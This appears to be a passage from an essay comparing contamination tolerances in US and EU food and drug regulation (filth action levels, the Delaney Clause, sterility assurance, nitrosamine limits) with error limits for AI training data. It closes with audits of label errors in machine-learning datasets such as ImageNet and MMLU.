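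The second leading case concerned 484 bags of Brazilian coffee that got wet in a New Orleans warehouse during Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The importer dried and brushed the mouldy beans, and a trial judge found them fit for food. Godbold (1970), in *United States of America v. 484 Bags, More or Less*, held that the judge had applied the wrong test, because the law covers food that contains filth "in any degree". The government's discretion over which violations to prosecute prevents absurd results. In practice the government tolerated 10% mouldy beans, and samples of this coffee averaged 15.1%. But it had never published the 10% figure, and the importer first heard of it in court.

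The appeals court sent the case back and said that the importer was entitled to know the limit. It said a judge could adopt the FDA's tolerance or a stricter one, but doubted that a judge could be more lenient. A company that stays within the tolerance can therefore still lose, so it has weaker protection than a provider has under the EU's presumption of conformity.

### A ceiling and a duty to do better

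The FDA now publishes its limits, called defect action levels, in FDA's *Food Defect Levels Handbook*. It may act against:

- peanut butter with an average of 30 or more insect fragments, or one or more rodent hairs, per 100 grams
- green coffee in which an average of 10% or more of the beans are mouldy
- tomato paste with an average mould count of 45% or more in six subsamples, if all six are above 40%

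The handbook justifies the levels by saying that it is "economically impractical" to produce food entirely free of harmless natural defects. They aren't meant as targets, and average defects in actual products are "much lower". The levels cover only defects that pose no inherent hazard, and the FDA can act against harmful food whatever its defect count. Coffee doesn't fit this rule well, because the handbook's glossary calls mould on green coffee beans a potential health hazard, and some of the moulds that grow on them produce toxins.

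Even a producer whose food is below the action level must, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect action levels* (2015), use quality controls that reduce natural defects to "the lowest level currently feasible". A company whose peanut butter has 25 insect fragments per 100 grams is below the action level, but it breaks this rule if it could feasibly reduce them to five. The AI Act's phrase "to the best extent possible" resembles this duty but has no such level attached.

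The same regulation forbids mixing a lot whose defects make it adulterated with another lot. Without this ban, a company could mix one part of a peanut butter lot containing 60 insect fragments per 100 grams with four parts of a lot containing ten. The mixture would have 20, well under the limit, but customers would eat just as many fragments in total. The ban makes the mixture unlawful whatever its final count, so the company can't dispose of a bad lot by diluting it. China's 5% limit on bad content in each source of training data is similar because the provider must apply it before combining the sources. A single error rate for the whole data set would let a provider hide a bad source among good ones.

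The levels have done little to push producers to improve. The FDA last revised the handbook in 1998, apart from corrections to references. The coffee level is the same as in the 1970 case, and the tomato paste level is slightly looser than the one the court adopted in 1956. Any tightening has to come from the duty to do what is "currently feasible", which is harder to enforce because an inspector has to show what the producer could have achieved.

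### The ban on substances that cause cancer

Congress treated carcinogens differently. The Delaney Clause of 1958, named after the New York congressman James Delaney, provides that no food additive is safe "if it is found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The FDA had allowed small residues of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, and Delaney wanted the door to such residues "slammed shut and locked". Congress passed a similar clause for colour additives in 1960. The health secretary, Arthur Flemming, told Congress that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of a carcinogen, so officials had no basis for setting a tolerance.

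Canners cannot remove every trace of mould, but manufacturers can obey a ban on an added ingredient by leaving it out. Manufacturers could therefore comply with the clause for dyes, and the later disputes were about whether it was worth enforcing when the risk was tiny.

By the 1980s scientists were putting numbers on such risks, and the FDA began to accept very small ones. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* complained in 1985 that this reduced the clause to "a redundant appendage" to the general rules on food safety. In August 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. Government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to a user at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red, and the FDA considered any risk below one in a million too small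 for the law to cover.

The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won. In *Public Citizen v. Young*, Williams (1987) agreed that the risks were trivial. For comparison, a person would run a one-in-a-million risk by eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a mould toxin, every 250 days. But the law's wording allowed no exception for trivial risks, and Congress had considered and rejected proposals for one. The FDA also argued that a dye with a trivial risk to humans did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, but the court rejected this argument because it would have created the same exception.

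Williams saw some sense in the absolute rule because cancer frightened people, legislators thought dyes had little value, and Congress could change the law if the science changed. But the rule could make products more dangerous. A manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to one that doesn't cause cancer but has a one-in-ten-million risk of poisoning someone.

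Whether a risk is "trivial" also depends on whether one considers a single person or the whole population. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had faced the worst-case lifetime cancer risk from Red No. 19, about 27 would have developed cancer from it. For Orange No. 17, the expected number is about 0.01. The FDA's one-in-a-million threshold would have allowed up to 240 cases.

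### Pesticides and the paradox

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pesticide residues in food, argued for the same exception and also lost. It wanted to keep allowing four pesticides in processed foods, including one used on raisins and tomato products, although it had found that all four caused cancer. In *Les v. Reilly*, Schroeder (1992) held that the clause bans every carcinogenic additive "regardless of the degree of risk involved".

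The EPA's best argument was that the law could ban a pesticide with a tiny risk while allowing a more dangerous one, a problem that became known as the Delaney paradox. The law allowed carcinogenic pesticides on raw crops within set tolerances, and the residue could remain in processed food as long as its concentration did not exceed the raw-food limit. If processing raised the concentration above that limit, as can happen when tomatoes become paste, the absolute ban applied, however small the risk. Schroeder replied that only Congress could replace the system with "a more enlightened" one.

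Industry representatives argued that removing pesticides with a one-in-a-million risk would hurt consumers more than it helped them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. Osteen's *Pesticide Regulation Issues* explains that this could happen because regulators who may consider only one kind of risk can't compare a pesticide with whatever farmers would use in its place. Enforcement was also slow. In 1994 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the EPA had proposed revoking the limits for the processed foods in the case but had not yet revoked the matching limits for raw crops.

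In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required a "reasonable certainty" that no harm would result from a person's combined exposure. The new test was looser for carcinogens with tiny risks but stricter in other ways. The Act applied it to both raw and processed food, generally required an extra tenfold safety margin to protect children, and gave the EPA ten years to reassess existing limits.

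The clause still applies to dyes. FDA (2025) announced in January that it was revoking the approval of Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines "as a matter of law". Two studies had found cancer in male rats given high doses, through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans. Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025) gives manufacturers' deadlines as January 2027 for food and January 2028 for drugs. The clause leaves officials no discretion, but the revocation still took decades. Red No. 3 was already one of three disputed dyes awaiting a final decision when the court ruled on the other two in 1987.

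### A zero defined by an approved test

Congress made one early exception to the Delaney Clause. Farmers were giving livestock diethylstilbestrol (DES), a growth-promoting hormone that causes cancer but passes quickly out of an animal's body. From 1962, a carcinogenic drug could go into animal feed if a government-approved test would find "no residue" of it in the meat, milk or eggs.

Representative Leonor Sullivan objected that new tests often revealed residues that older ones had missed. She recalled that the government had spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from the market after such a discovery. Congress voted down her amendment, so whether a food legally had zero residue came to depend on which test was used.

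The FDA's method for choosing one, as described in FDA's *Phibro Animal Health Corp.; Carbadox in Medicated Swine Feed* (2023), starts from a level of risk:

1. From animal studies, the FDA calculates the concentration in the whole diet that gives the test animals a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in a million.
2. It converts this into a limit for each food. If the limit for the whole diet were one part per billion and pork made up a third of the diet, the limit for pork would be three parts per billion.
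3. It picks a marker, a substance that laboratories can measure and whose concentration has a known relationship to that of the dangerous residue. It then calculates how much marker is present when the dangerous residue reaches its limit.
4. The manufacturer has to supply a test that can detect that amount of marker or less.

Courts had forbidden agencies to excuse an additive because its risk was below one in a million, but the FDA could use the same figure to decide how sensitive a test had to be. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended this use in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995). It reasoned that rejecting an insensitive test keeps a drug banned, so the figure did not provide a way around the ban. It also concluded that the FDA did not have to adopt a more sensitive test whenever one appeared. But the FDA had been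 treating meat as having "no residue" even when the approved test found some, as long as the amount was below the calculated limit. The office rejected that practice, and since 2002 "no residue" has meant that the approved test detects nothing.

A manufacturer now has a reason to offer a test that is only just sensitive enough, because a more sensitive one could find residues that the law would then forbid. For some other contaminants, the amount treated as zero falls as instruments improve. Where no limit exists, FDA's *Action Levels for Poisonous or Deleterious Substances* (2000) allows the agency to act at "the minimal detectable level". A food can therefore become unlawful even though neither it nor the evidence of harm has changed.

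Carbadox, an antibiotic for pigs, shows how such a zero can fail. The test that the FDA approved in 1998 measured a marker called QCA, which the agency does not consider a cancer risk. Officials believed that the dangerous residues disappeared within 72 hours and that QCA lasted longer, so they did not require data on how the two were related. Relying on the test, they cut the waiting time between a pig's last dose and slaughter from 70 days to 42. Later studies undermined their assumption, and in 2023 the FDA revoked its approval of the test because there was "no established relationship" between QCA and the dangerous residues. A passing result therefore had not shown whether a pig's liver met the requirement behind the test.

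The FDA proposed to withdraw carbadox at the same time. Koblitz, Snow and colleagues (2024) report in *From the Porcine to the Ridiculous to the Court of Appeals* that the drug's manufacturer, Phibro, sued over the test and that a court dismissed the case as premature. In November 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) complained to the FDA that carbadox was still on sale, nearly two years after it had lost its only approved test.

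### Zero or 100 bacteria per gram

The bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* can kill frail people and cause miscarriages, and it occurs in foods that people eat without cooking, such as smoked fish and soft cheese. American regulators treat ready-to-eat food as adulterated if a test detects any of the bacteria. The EU allows up to 100 bacteria per gram in foods where they can't grow, and in other foods if the producer can show that the count will stay below 100 until the end of the shelf life. Otherwise, tests must find none in 25-gram samples.

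A limit of zero in 25 grams also applies only to what a test can find. If a batch of smoked fish contains one bacterium per 100 grams, scattered at random, a 25-gram sample will miss it 78% of the time, and five such samples will all miss it 29% of the time. The bacterium can multiply in a refrigerator, and about 13 doublings would bring the batch to about 100 per gram. So a food in which it can grow may pass the test at the factory and be dangerous by the time somebody eats it. A dry biscuit with 20 per gram would fail the American test, even though its count won't rise.

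The EU's distinction matches the risk more closely, but it relies on the producer's evidence about growth. The American rule is simpler to enforce, but it gives companies a reason not to test their own products, since one positive result can make a whole batch unsaleable.

Infection rates don't show which rule protects people better. The EU has reported more cases per person in recent years than the United States, which has zero tolerance, but the EU's population is older, and eating habits and case reporting differ. Reported cases in the EU have also risen during years when its limit of 100 stayed the same, so something other than the limit must affect them.

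### Whether tolerances betray the purpose

People who distrust tolerances fear that a permitted amount of a defect becomes an acceptable amount. The history of the filth rules partly supports this fear, because the levels have barely changed in decades. But insect fragments in peanut butter don't make people ill, and manufacturers still have a duty to go below the ceiling. Among the defects described here, mouldy coffee raises the most serious concern. Swaim's opinion also contains a good argument for strictness in general. If a limit is set exactly where danger begins, every item over the limit that inspectors miss is hazardous, while a stricter limit leaves a margin.

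The opposite complaint, that requirements of literally zero misdirect effort, is convincing for Orange No. 17 and Red No. 3, because officials, courts and manufacturers spent years on dyes whose removal will probably prevent no cancers. The more serious claim, that such bans push companies towards riskier substitutes, is plausible but less well supported, because Williams's example was hypothetical and nobody compared the two kinds of rule on similar products.

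The "no residue" rule for carbadox, a drug given to pigs, is the clearest case here of a requirement that lost its effect in practice. It failed because nobody had established that the residue being measured was a reliable indicator of the carcinogenic residue. A percentage limit would have failed for the same reason.

### What machine-learning data lack

The filth limits work partly because the law treats harmless and harmful defects separately. A provider can't separate label errors as easily, because an error count doesn't distinguish a harmless mistake from one that belongs to a damaging cluster.

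Food inspectors also have an agreed unit and an agreed method. The mould count was inaccurate, but the government and the canners both accepted it, so the court could set a limit of 40%. Machine learning has no agreed unit or method for measuring label errors, though a standards committee could supply both.

Feasibility is also easier to judge for food than for machine learning data. Hundreds of companies may make much the same product, so the FDA can learn what careful companies achieve. Data sets differ more from one another, and providers have no general duty to publish their error rates.

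Access to the evidence is the hardest condition to reproduce for AI. An inspector can buy a jar of tomato paste and find traces of the rotten tomatoes that went into it, but no accepted test can determine from a finished AI system what share of its training labels were wrong. The authority therefore has to obtain the data from the provider and pay competent people to check them, and privacy law may limit who can look at the patients' images.

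## How drug regulation handled sterility and impurities

Drug regulators have long dealt with microbial contamination that rarely shows up in tests of the finished product. The European standard for sterilised medical devices, CEN's *EN 556-1* (2024), defines "sterile" as "free from viable micro-organisms". Injectable drugs must also be sterile, because one contaminated vial can cause a serious infection. But testing a vial destroys it, so manufacturers cannot test the vials they sell.

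### What the sterility test can detect

The standard 14-day test typically takes 20 containers from a large batch and allows no growth in any of them. If it detects every contaminated container it samples, the formula for clean samples, here (1 − p)^20, gives these chances of passing:

| Share contaminated | Contaminated units in a batch of 10,000 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 12% |
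| 1% | 100 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 98% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 99.8% |

The FDA uses the 0.1% case in its 2004 guidance on sterile drugs to warn manufacturers about the test's limits. By the same reasoning as for X-ray labels, a clean result rules out only contamination rates above about 14%.

The test can also miss microbes in the containers it does sample. *Microbial Landscape of Pharmaceutical Failures* (Jimenez, 2026), a review of 21 years of American drug recalls, points out that analysts usually make a subjective judgement of whether the liquid is cloudy, and can overlook a thin layer of growth at the bottom.

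As in plant inspection, companies may not keep repeating a sterility test until they pass. The FDA lets them disregard microbial growth only if they can unequivocally attribute it to a laboratory error.

### Calculating what a steriliser leaves alive

Because the product test is weak, regulators rely on a calculation about the process. EN 556-1 allows the label "STERILE" only if the probability of a living microbe on a device, called the sterility assurance level, is at most one in a million. The standard explains that heat and other treatments kill microbes roughly exponentially, so some chance of survival remains however long the treatment lasts.

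An older edition of the US Pharmacopeia, the official book of American drug standards, works through an example in USP's *Sterilization and Sterility Assurance of Compendial Articles*. The method has four steps:

1. Count the microbes on the product before sterilisation. The example assumes 100 per item.
2. Measure the D value, the time a treatment takes to kill 90% of them. For the spores of one very heat-resistant bacterium, the example gives 1.5 minutes in steam at 121 °C.
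3. Extrapolate to the target. Two D values (three minutes) reduce 100 microbes to one. Six more (nine minutes) reduce the expected number to a millionth, which means that about one item in a million has a survivor.
4. Validate the process. Engineers place temperature sensors and resistant spores inside products in a fully loaded steriliser and run the cycle repeatedly. They then monitor production runs and requalify the equipment periodically.

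If N₀ is the starting number, t the treatment time and N the expected number of survivors per item, then

log₁₀ N = log₁₀ N₀ − t/D

For the 12-minute cycle this gives 2 − 8 = −6, or one in a million.

Nobody can observe a one-in-a-million survival rate directly, but engineers can check the same line where survivors are common enough to count, by using shorter treatments or starting with more spores. If they put a million of the spores on each test strip and heat the strips for 12 minutes, about one strip in 100 should still show growth.

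The result depends heavily on the D value and the starting number of microbes. If the true D value is two minutes, the 12-minute cycle achieves only six tenfold reductions, and one item in 10,000 has a survivor. Starting with 10,000 microbes per item at the original D value has the same effect. Manufacturers of products that tolerate heat can guard against such errors by assuming that each item starts with a million highly resistant spores and heating it for 12 D values, or 18 minutes in this example. Manufacturers of heat-sensitive products depend much more on knowing which microbes are there.

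The process criterion is far stricter than the product test. A batch of 10,000 items that just meets it has a 1% chance of containing any contaminated items. If ten of the 10,000 items are contaminated, the batch exceeds the process limit a thousandfold but still passes the product test 98% of the time. According to Fierce Pharma's *Guidance tells how to skip the sterility test*, the FDA lets manufacturers omit the test on finished units if they demonstrate sufficient control of sterilisation. For veterinary medicines, a recital in the European Commission's *Regulation 2025/2091* (2025) rejects "sole reliance on end testing" as proof of sterility.

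An assessor checking compliance with EN 556-1 examines records, as would an assessor checking whether a developer followed a process required by an AI standard. But the EN 556-1 records must also show that the process achieves a stated result. A manufacturer that followed its own procedure perfectly would still fail if the chance of a viable microorganism on a device were one in 1,000, because the standard allows at most one in a million.

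The one-in-a-million figure is a convention. USP calls it "generally accepted" and the remaining risk "acceptably remote", without estimating how many infections would follow. CEN also lets manufacturers ask regulators for a looser figure, for example when a product can't withstand the full treatment. The calculation covers only microbes that survive sterilisation, not those that enter later through a leaking bag or a defective syringe cap, both of which Jimenez lists among the reasons for recalls.

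### Filling vials without a final sterilisation

Many drugs, including most biological ones, would not survive sterilisation in their final containers, so manufacturers sterilise the drug (often by filtration), the container and the stopper separately. They then put them together in a clean room, a process called aseptic filling. Any contamination at this stage comes from people, air or equipment, and no later treatment kills it. The finished product therefore has no D value and no survival curve to extrapolate.

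Manufacturers simulate production by running the filling line with a nutrient liquid in place of the drug. They incubate the filled containers for at least 14 days and count those in which something grows. The FDA recommends at least three successful runs in a row for a new line and then one every six months, usually with at least 5,000 to 10,000 containers. The runs should include stressful conditions such as shift changes, stoppages and the maximum number of staff. Everyone authorised to enter the filling room during production should take part at least once a year.

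Some of the rules stop companies from making a simulation easier than real production. For example, workers who clear containers from the line after a stoppage may not remove more than they would in production, because that could take contaminated containers out of the test.

If a run of 10,000 containers shows no contamination, the 95% upper limit on the contamination rate is about one in 3,300. That is 300 times higher than one in a million, so the pass mark matters. Under the FDA's guidance, one contaminated container in a run of 10,000 leads to an investigation and possibly a repeat, while two lead to revalidation of the line. According to Hogan Lovells' *Can sterile drug manufacturers implement EU GMP Annex 1 requirements before August*, the EU's 2008 rules were similar, but the 2022 revision is stricter and treats any growth as a failure.

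Suppose a line contaminates one container in 10,000. A run of 10,000 containers then has a 74% chance of producing at most one contaminated container and a 37% chance of none. Over four runs, the line has a 29% chance of avoiding mandatory revalidation under the American rule, but only a 2% chance of avoiding any failure under the European rule.

American Pharmaceutical Review's *How Much Sterility Assurance is Enough?* argues that regulators shouldn't describe simulation results as assurance of sterility. A simulation gives a contamination rate, which was around one in 1,000 in the 1980s and is much lower on modern lines that keep people away from the product. Yet drugs are all labelled "sterile", whether they were made in old clean rooms, made in modern sealed equipment or sterilised as a final step. The criticism of the label is fair, because a hospital can't tell from it how strong the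 evidence is.

The absolute duty also remains in force. A company must meet the criterion to operate the line, but the law still prohibits selling a contaminated vial. The FDA warns that passing a simulation does not permit any contaminated unit in a batch on sale, and that a manufacturer is "fully liable for the shipment of any nonsterile unit". The EU's legislators, by contrast, softened the duty itself in the case of "free of errors".

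American companies also recall drugs when the evidence of sterility is inadequate, even if nobody has found a microbe in them. This "lack of assurance of sterility" was the main reason for recalls of sterile drugs throughout the 21 years that Jimenez reviewed. In a sample of 1,000 enforcement reports from 2019 to 2025, 39 cited concerns from an FDA inspection and 641 cited only unspecified violations of manufacturing rules. Most of the recalled drugs were filled aseptically, but so are most injectable drugs. The counts therefore don't show that aseptic filling has a higher recall rate. They also don't show how many patients the recalls protected.

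### A daily limit for impurities that damage DNA

Chemical synthesis leaves traces of other substances in every drug, and some of these impurities can cause cancer by damaging DNA. Regulators accept a small calculated risk of cancer from impurities in medicines, although the Delaney Clause forbids such a risk from food additives.

The main guideline is ICH's *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), known as M7. Drug regulators and companies agree on common rules through ICH. If nobody has tested whether a DNA-damaging impurity causes cancer, M7 allows an intake of up to 1.5 micrograms a day over a lifetime, which corresponds to a theoretical extra cancer risk of one in 100,000.

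For an impurity with its own cancer data, the calculation starts from the TD50, the daily dose at which half the test animals develop tumours. Toxicologists assume that risk falls in a straight line from there to zero. Half is 50,000 in 100,000, so

dose for a risk of one in 100,000 = TD50 / 50,000

For the nitrosamine NDMA, the TD50 in rats is about 0.096 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Dividing this by 50,000 and multiplying by 50 kilograms, the guideline's standard adult weight, gives the limit regulators use, 96 nanograms a day.

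The 1.5 microgram figure comes from applying similar arithmetic to a wide range of known carcinogens and choosing an intake low enough for most of them. It is too high for the few very potent groups that M7 calls the "cohort of concern", which include nitrosamines.

ICH calls the risk figure "highly hypothetical" and considers the true increase in cancer likely to be much smaller. Nobody could check the figure in patients. Among a million people taking a drug with the permitted impurity every day for life, the calculation predicts at most ten extra cancers, while more than 330,000 of those people would get cancer anyway. But the limit has a published basis in evidence about harm, which China's 5% limit on bad training data lacks.

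### How nitrosamines got into medicines

In July 2018, companies began recalling valsartan, a common blood pressure drug, after tests found the nitrosamine NDMA in an ingredient from the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai. In 2012, the company had switched to a production process that created NDMA. Routine purity tests did not cover NDMA, so the drug kept passing them for years. M7, the international guideline on mutagenic impurities, might not have helped, because it dates from 2014 and generally doesn't apply to drugs already on the market. Companies later found nitrosamines in other drugs, including the heartburn medicine ranitidine.

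Some valsartan tablets contained about 17 micrograms of NDMA, roughly 177 times the daily limit. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose every day for four years, there would be one extra case of cancer. The straight-line model gives a similar answer, since a risk of 177 in 100,000 over a 70-year lifetime becomes about one in 10,000 over four years. Regulators could therefore remove the tablets from sale and still advise patients to continue treatment until they had a replacement, because untreated high blood pressure was the greater danger.

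In February 2021 the FDA recommended limits for six nitrosamines and a reporting threshold of 26.5 nanograms a day for any others, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Recommended Acceptable Intake Limits for Nitrosamines* (2023). The problem then grew because some drugs can turn into nitrosamines themselves, for example by reacting with traces of nitrite in a tablet's inactive ingredients. These impurities are often specific to one drug and usually have no cancer data of their own.

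In August 2023 the FDA began setting limits for nitrosamine impurities by predicting their potency from their chemical structure. The categories and limits below come from the FDA's *CDER Nitrosamine Impurity Acceptable Intake Limits*, with one example drug per category. A listing doesn't mean anyone has found the impurity in that drug.

| Predicted potency | Limit per day | Drug that could form such a nitrosamine |
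|---|---|---|
| Category 1, highest | 26.5 nanograms | Amitriptyline, an antidepressant |
| Category 2 | 100 nanograms | Sertraline, an antidepressant |
| Category 3 | 400 nanograms | Varenicline, used to stop smoking |
| Category 4 | 1,500 nanograms | Atenolol, for high blood pressure |
| Category 5, lowest | 1,500 nanograms | Amlodipine, for high blood pressure |

The two weakest categories get the general M7 limit of 1.5 micrograms. European regulators use the same approach but allow only 18 nanograms in the first category, so the method still leaves room for judgement.

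Manufacturers struggled to meet several limits. In 2021 the FDA set a limit of 37 nanograms a day for the nitrosamine in varenicline but temporarily allowed up to 185 to avoid a shortage. The limit is now 400, because the impurity's structure puts it in the third category. In 2020 the agency temporarily allowed the tuberculosis drug rifampin to contain 5 parts per million of another nitrosamine, about 30 times the limit at the time, because patients could die without the drug. The current list still refers rifampin manufacturers to a separate table of interim limits.

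The two changes for varenicline had different justifications. The temporary limit was meant to protect supply, and the added risk was easy to calculate because five times the intake meant five times the theoretical risk. The permanent increase followed from a new estimate of the impurity's potency. That is a legitimate reason to loosen a limit, although the estimate was predicted from chemical structure rather than measured in a cancer study.

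The FDA also extended the deadline for dealing with these drug-specific nitrosamines. Companies had until 1 August 2025 to finish testing and submit any necessary changes, and the FDA was still holding to that date in April 2025, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Updates NDSRI Implementation Timelines to Request Progress Report* (2025). *FDA Softens August 2025 NDSRI Deadline* (Snow, 2025) reports that on 23 June the agency agreed to accept progress reports in place of the submitted changes, though testing was still due in August. Sidley's *US FDA Revises Deadline for Submitting Changes to Mitigate Nitrosamine Impurities* (2025) explains that some products might need a new formulation, which can disrupt supply. The extension prolonged patients' exposure but did not change the limits.

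### Which of these conditions machine learning can meet

The sterility calculation works because a physical model links treatment time to surviving microbes. A similar model for removing wrong labels through repeated review would probably be too optimistic, because the errors that survive the first review tend to be the hardest to notice. Under such a model, seven reviews would reduce a 5% error rate to below one in a million if each reviewer independently caught 80% of the remaining errors.

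Microbes differ in how hard they are to kill, but engineers can assume that all of them are as tough as a very resistant spore. This approach doesn't work for label errors, because in the worst case reviewers share the labeller's mistake and never catch it.

Labelling is more like aseptic filling, since people introduce the errors and no final treatment removes them. A provider could copy the simulated run by sending X-rays with independently confirmed diagnoses through its whole labelling process, at normal speed and with its usual staff, and counting the wrong labels. Hospitals could likewise test every overseer yearly with planted faults. Such runs could support claims of one error in hundreds or thousands, but not one in a million. Their results would also depend on the confirmed diagnoses being right and on the test cases being as difficult as real ones.

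A dose-response relation should be easier to obtain for data errors than for carcinogens, because developers can add errors to the training data and test the system itself, without extrapolating from rats to people. But they lack a counterpart to the 1.5 micrograms, a cautious default for untested cases. Setting one would require many comparable experiments.

Independent inspection depends mostly on what the law requires. FDA inspectors visit drug factories and can act on what they find, but the AI Act's self-assessment procedure does not guarantee that an outsider will watch the labelling process.

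Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawing a system that runs on the provider's own servers could be quicker than collecting vials from hospitals, but tracing the defect is harder. A drug company can identify the vials from a faulty run by their batch number, whereas a faulty batch of training labels may have gone into several systems, and the only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain each one without it.

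## What audits of machine-learning datasets found

In 2021 several EU governments objected to the draft AI Act, arguing that error-free data do not exist. Audits of public data sets support this claim. Researchers have found faults in nearly every set they checked, affecting from 0.15% of the labels in a collection of handwritten digits to 57% of the questions sampled from a virology test. Most of these sets are benchmarks, public tests that developers use to compare AI systems. The figures are hard to compare because each depends on which items the auditors looked at and what they counted as an error.

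### How confident learning finds suspect labels

Reading every label in a large collection is expensive, so auditors often use software to pick out the suspicious ones. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, described a widely used method, which compares each label with the predictions of a system trained on other items from the same collection. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train a system on three of them, have it estimate the probability of each category for every item in the fourth, and repeat until every item has such "out-of-sample" probabilities. A system that had trained on an item could have memorised its wrong label.
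2. Set a threshold for each category. This is the average probability the system gives to that category among the items labelled with it.
3. Build a table of given labels against likely true ones, called the confident joint. An item counts towards a category if its probability reaches that category's threshold. If it reaches several, the most probable one wins, and if it reaches none, the item is left out.
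4. Scale each row of the table to match the number of items with that label. The cells where the two labels differ then give the estimated number of errors.
5. Ask people to review the suspect items.

If C(i, j) is the number of items labelled i that probably belong to j, and n(i) is the number of all items labelled i, step 4 estimates the true number in that cell as

n(i) × C(i, j) / (sum of row i)

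Suppose a hospital has ten X-rays, four labelled "pneumonia" and six labelled "no pneumonia".

| X-ray | Given label | Predicted probability of pneumonia | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pneumonia | 55% | Pneumonia |
| B | Pneumonia | 52% | Pneumonia |
| C | Pneumonia | 45% | Pneumonia |
| D | Pneumonia | 8% | No pneumonia |
| E | No pneumonia | 5% | No pneumonia |
| F | No pneumonia | 10% | No pneumonia |
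| G | No pneumonia | 10% | No pneumonia |
| H | No pneumonia | 15% | No pneumonia |
| I | No pneumonia | 35% | Neither |
| J | No pneumonia | 45% | Pneumonia |

The threshold for pneumonia is 40%, the average of the first four probabilities. The threshold for "no pneumonia" is 80%, the average probability of "no pneumonia" for the other six X-rays. X-ray I reaches neither threshold, with 35% for pneumonia and 65% for "no pneumonia".

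In the "pneumonia" row of the confident joint, three items match their label and one doesn't. In the "no pneumonia" row, four match and one doesn't. Scaling that row from five items to six turns its one suspected error into 1.2. The estimate is therefore 2.2 errors in ten labels, or 22%, and a radiologist would review items D and J.

The thresholds matter for C and J, which both have a 45% probability of pneumonia. A cruder method that took the more likely answer would count both as "no pneumonia" and would flag C rather than J. Confident learning counts both as pneumonia, because 45% is high for a system that rarely gives pneumonia a high probability.

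Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that, under certain conditions, confident learning finds all the wrong labels and flags no correct ones. One condition is that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true category. This is a reasonable approximation when labellers confuse leopards with jaguars. It fits X-rays badly, because labellers miss faint cases of pneumonia more often than obvious ones, and the system is probably also less accurate on the faint cases. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, differed from those that people recognised.

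### Ten test sets in 2021

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten popular test sets. They showed flagged items to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Five workers looked at each item, and it counted as an error if fewer than three of them chose the given label. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and the workers confirmed 51% of the flags they checked. Six of the ten sets give an idea of the range:

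| Test set | Contents | Labels flagged | Checked flags confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 1.0% | 15% | 0.15% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.5% | 90% | 1.4% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 5.2% | 55% | 2.9% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 5.3% | 73% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 10.9% | 54% | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 13.5% | 75% | 10.1% |

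Since 85 of the 100 flagged digits had the right label, an authority could not use the software's output alone as proof of a breach. The software also misses errors. Experts who examined a sample of ImageNet photographs that it had not flagged found problems with 16% of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimate that the true error rate for ImageNet is closer to 20% than 6%.

Much of that increase comes from photographs that fit two labels, such as a picture of a dog on a sofa. Only 3.2% of the unflagged photographs clearly belonged in the other category the experts were offered. If only clear mistakes of that kind are counted, in both flagged and unflagged photographs, the experts' figures imply an overall error rate of about 5%. Estimates of ImageNet's error rate are therefore 5%, 6% or 20%, depending on who checks the labels and what they count as an error.

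These reviews also give some idea of how much work "to the best extent possible" might require. The workers spent about five seconds on each label, so having five workers check each of the 5,440 flagged photographs would take about 38 hours of paid work in total. Experts took 67 seconds per label, so having two experts check each of the 50,000 photographs would take about 1,860 hours. A provider that had not done the first check would struggle to argue that it had done its best. It is much less clear whether Article 10 requires the second. A standard could reasonably require something in between, with people reviewing every flagged label and also a random sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many errors the software missed.

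Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 image-recognition systems, but it greatly changed their ranking on the 1,428 photographs for which the workers had agreed on a different label. On those photographs, NASNet, a large system, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. If such photographs made up 9% of the test instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected test as a whole.

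Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large systems learn the labellers' habits, including those that produce wrong labels. This is plausible, but the study's design may exaggerate the effect. A ResNet-50 selected the suspect photographs and proposed the replacement labels, which gives similar systems an advantage.

### Random samples and model mistakes

In a later audit, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues drew 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Fourteen experts checked all 5,700 questions and found more than 9% faulty. Weighted by the size of each subject, the estimated error rate for the whole exam is 6.49%.

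Some questions had a wrong answer in the key, and others had several right answers or none. Copying errors had damaged some, for instance by turning the second line of a question into its first answer option. Questions on professional law were based on American law but didn't specify this, so their answers may be wrong in other countries. One faulty virology question included a suggestion to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks.

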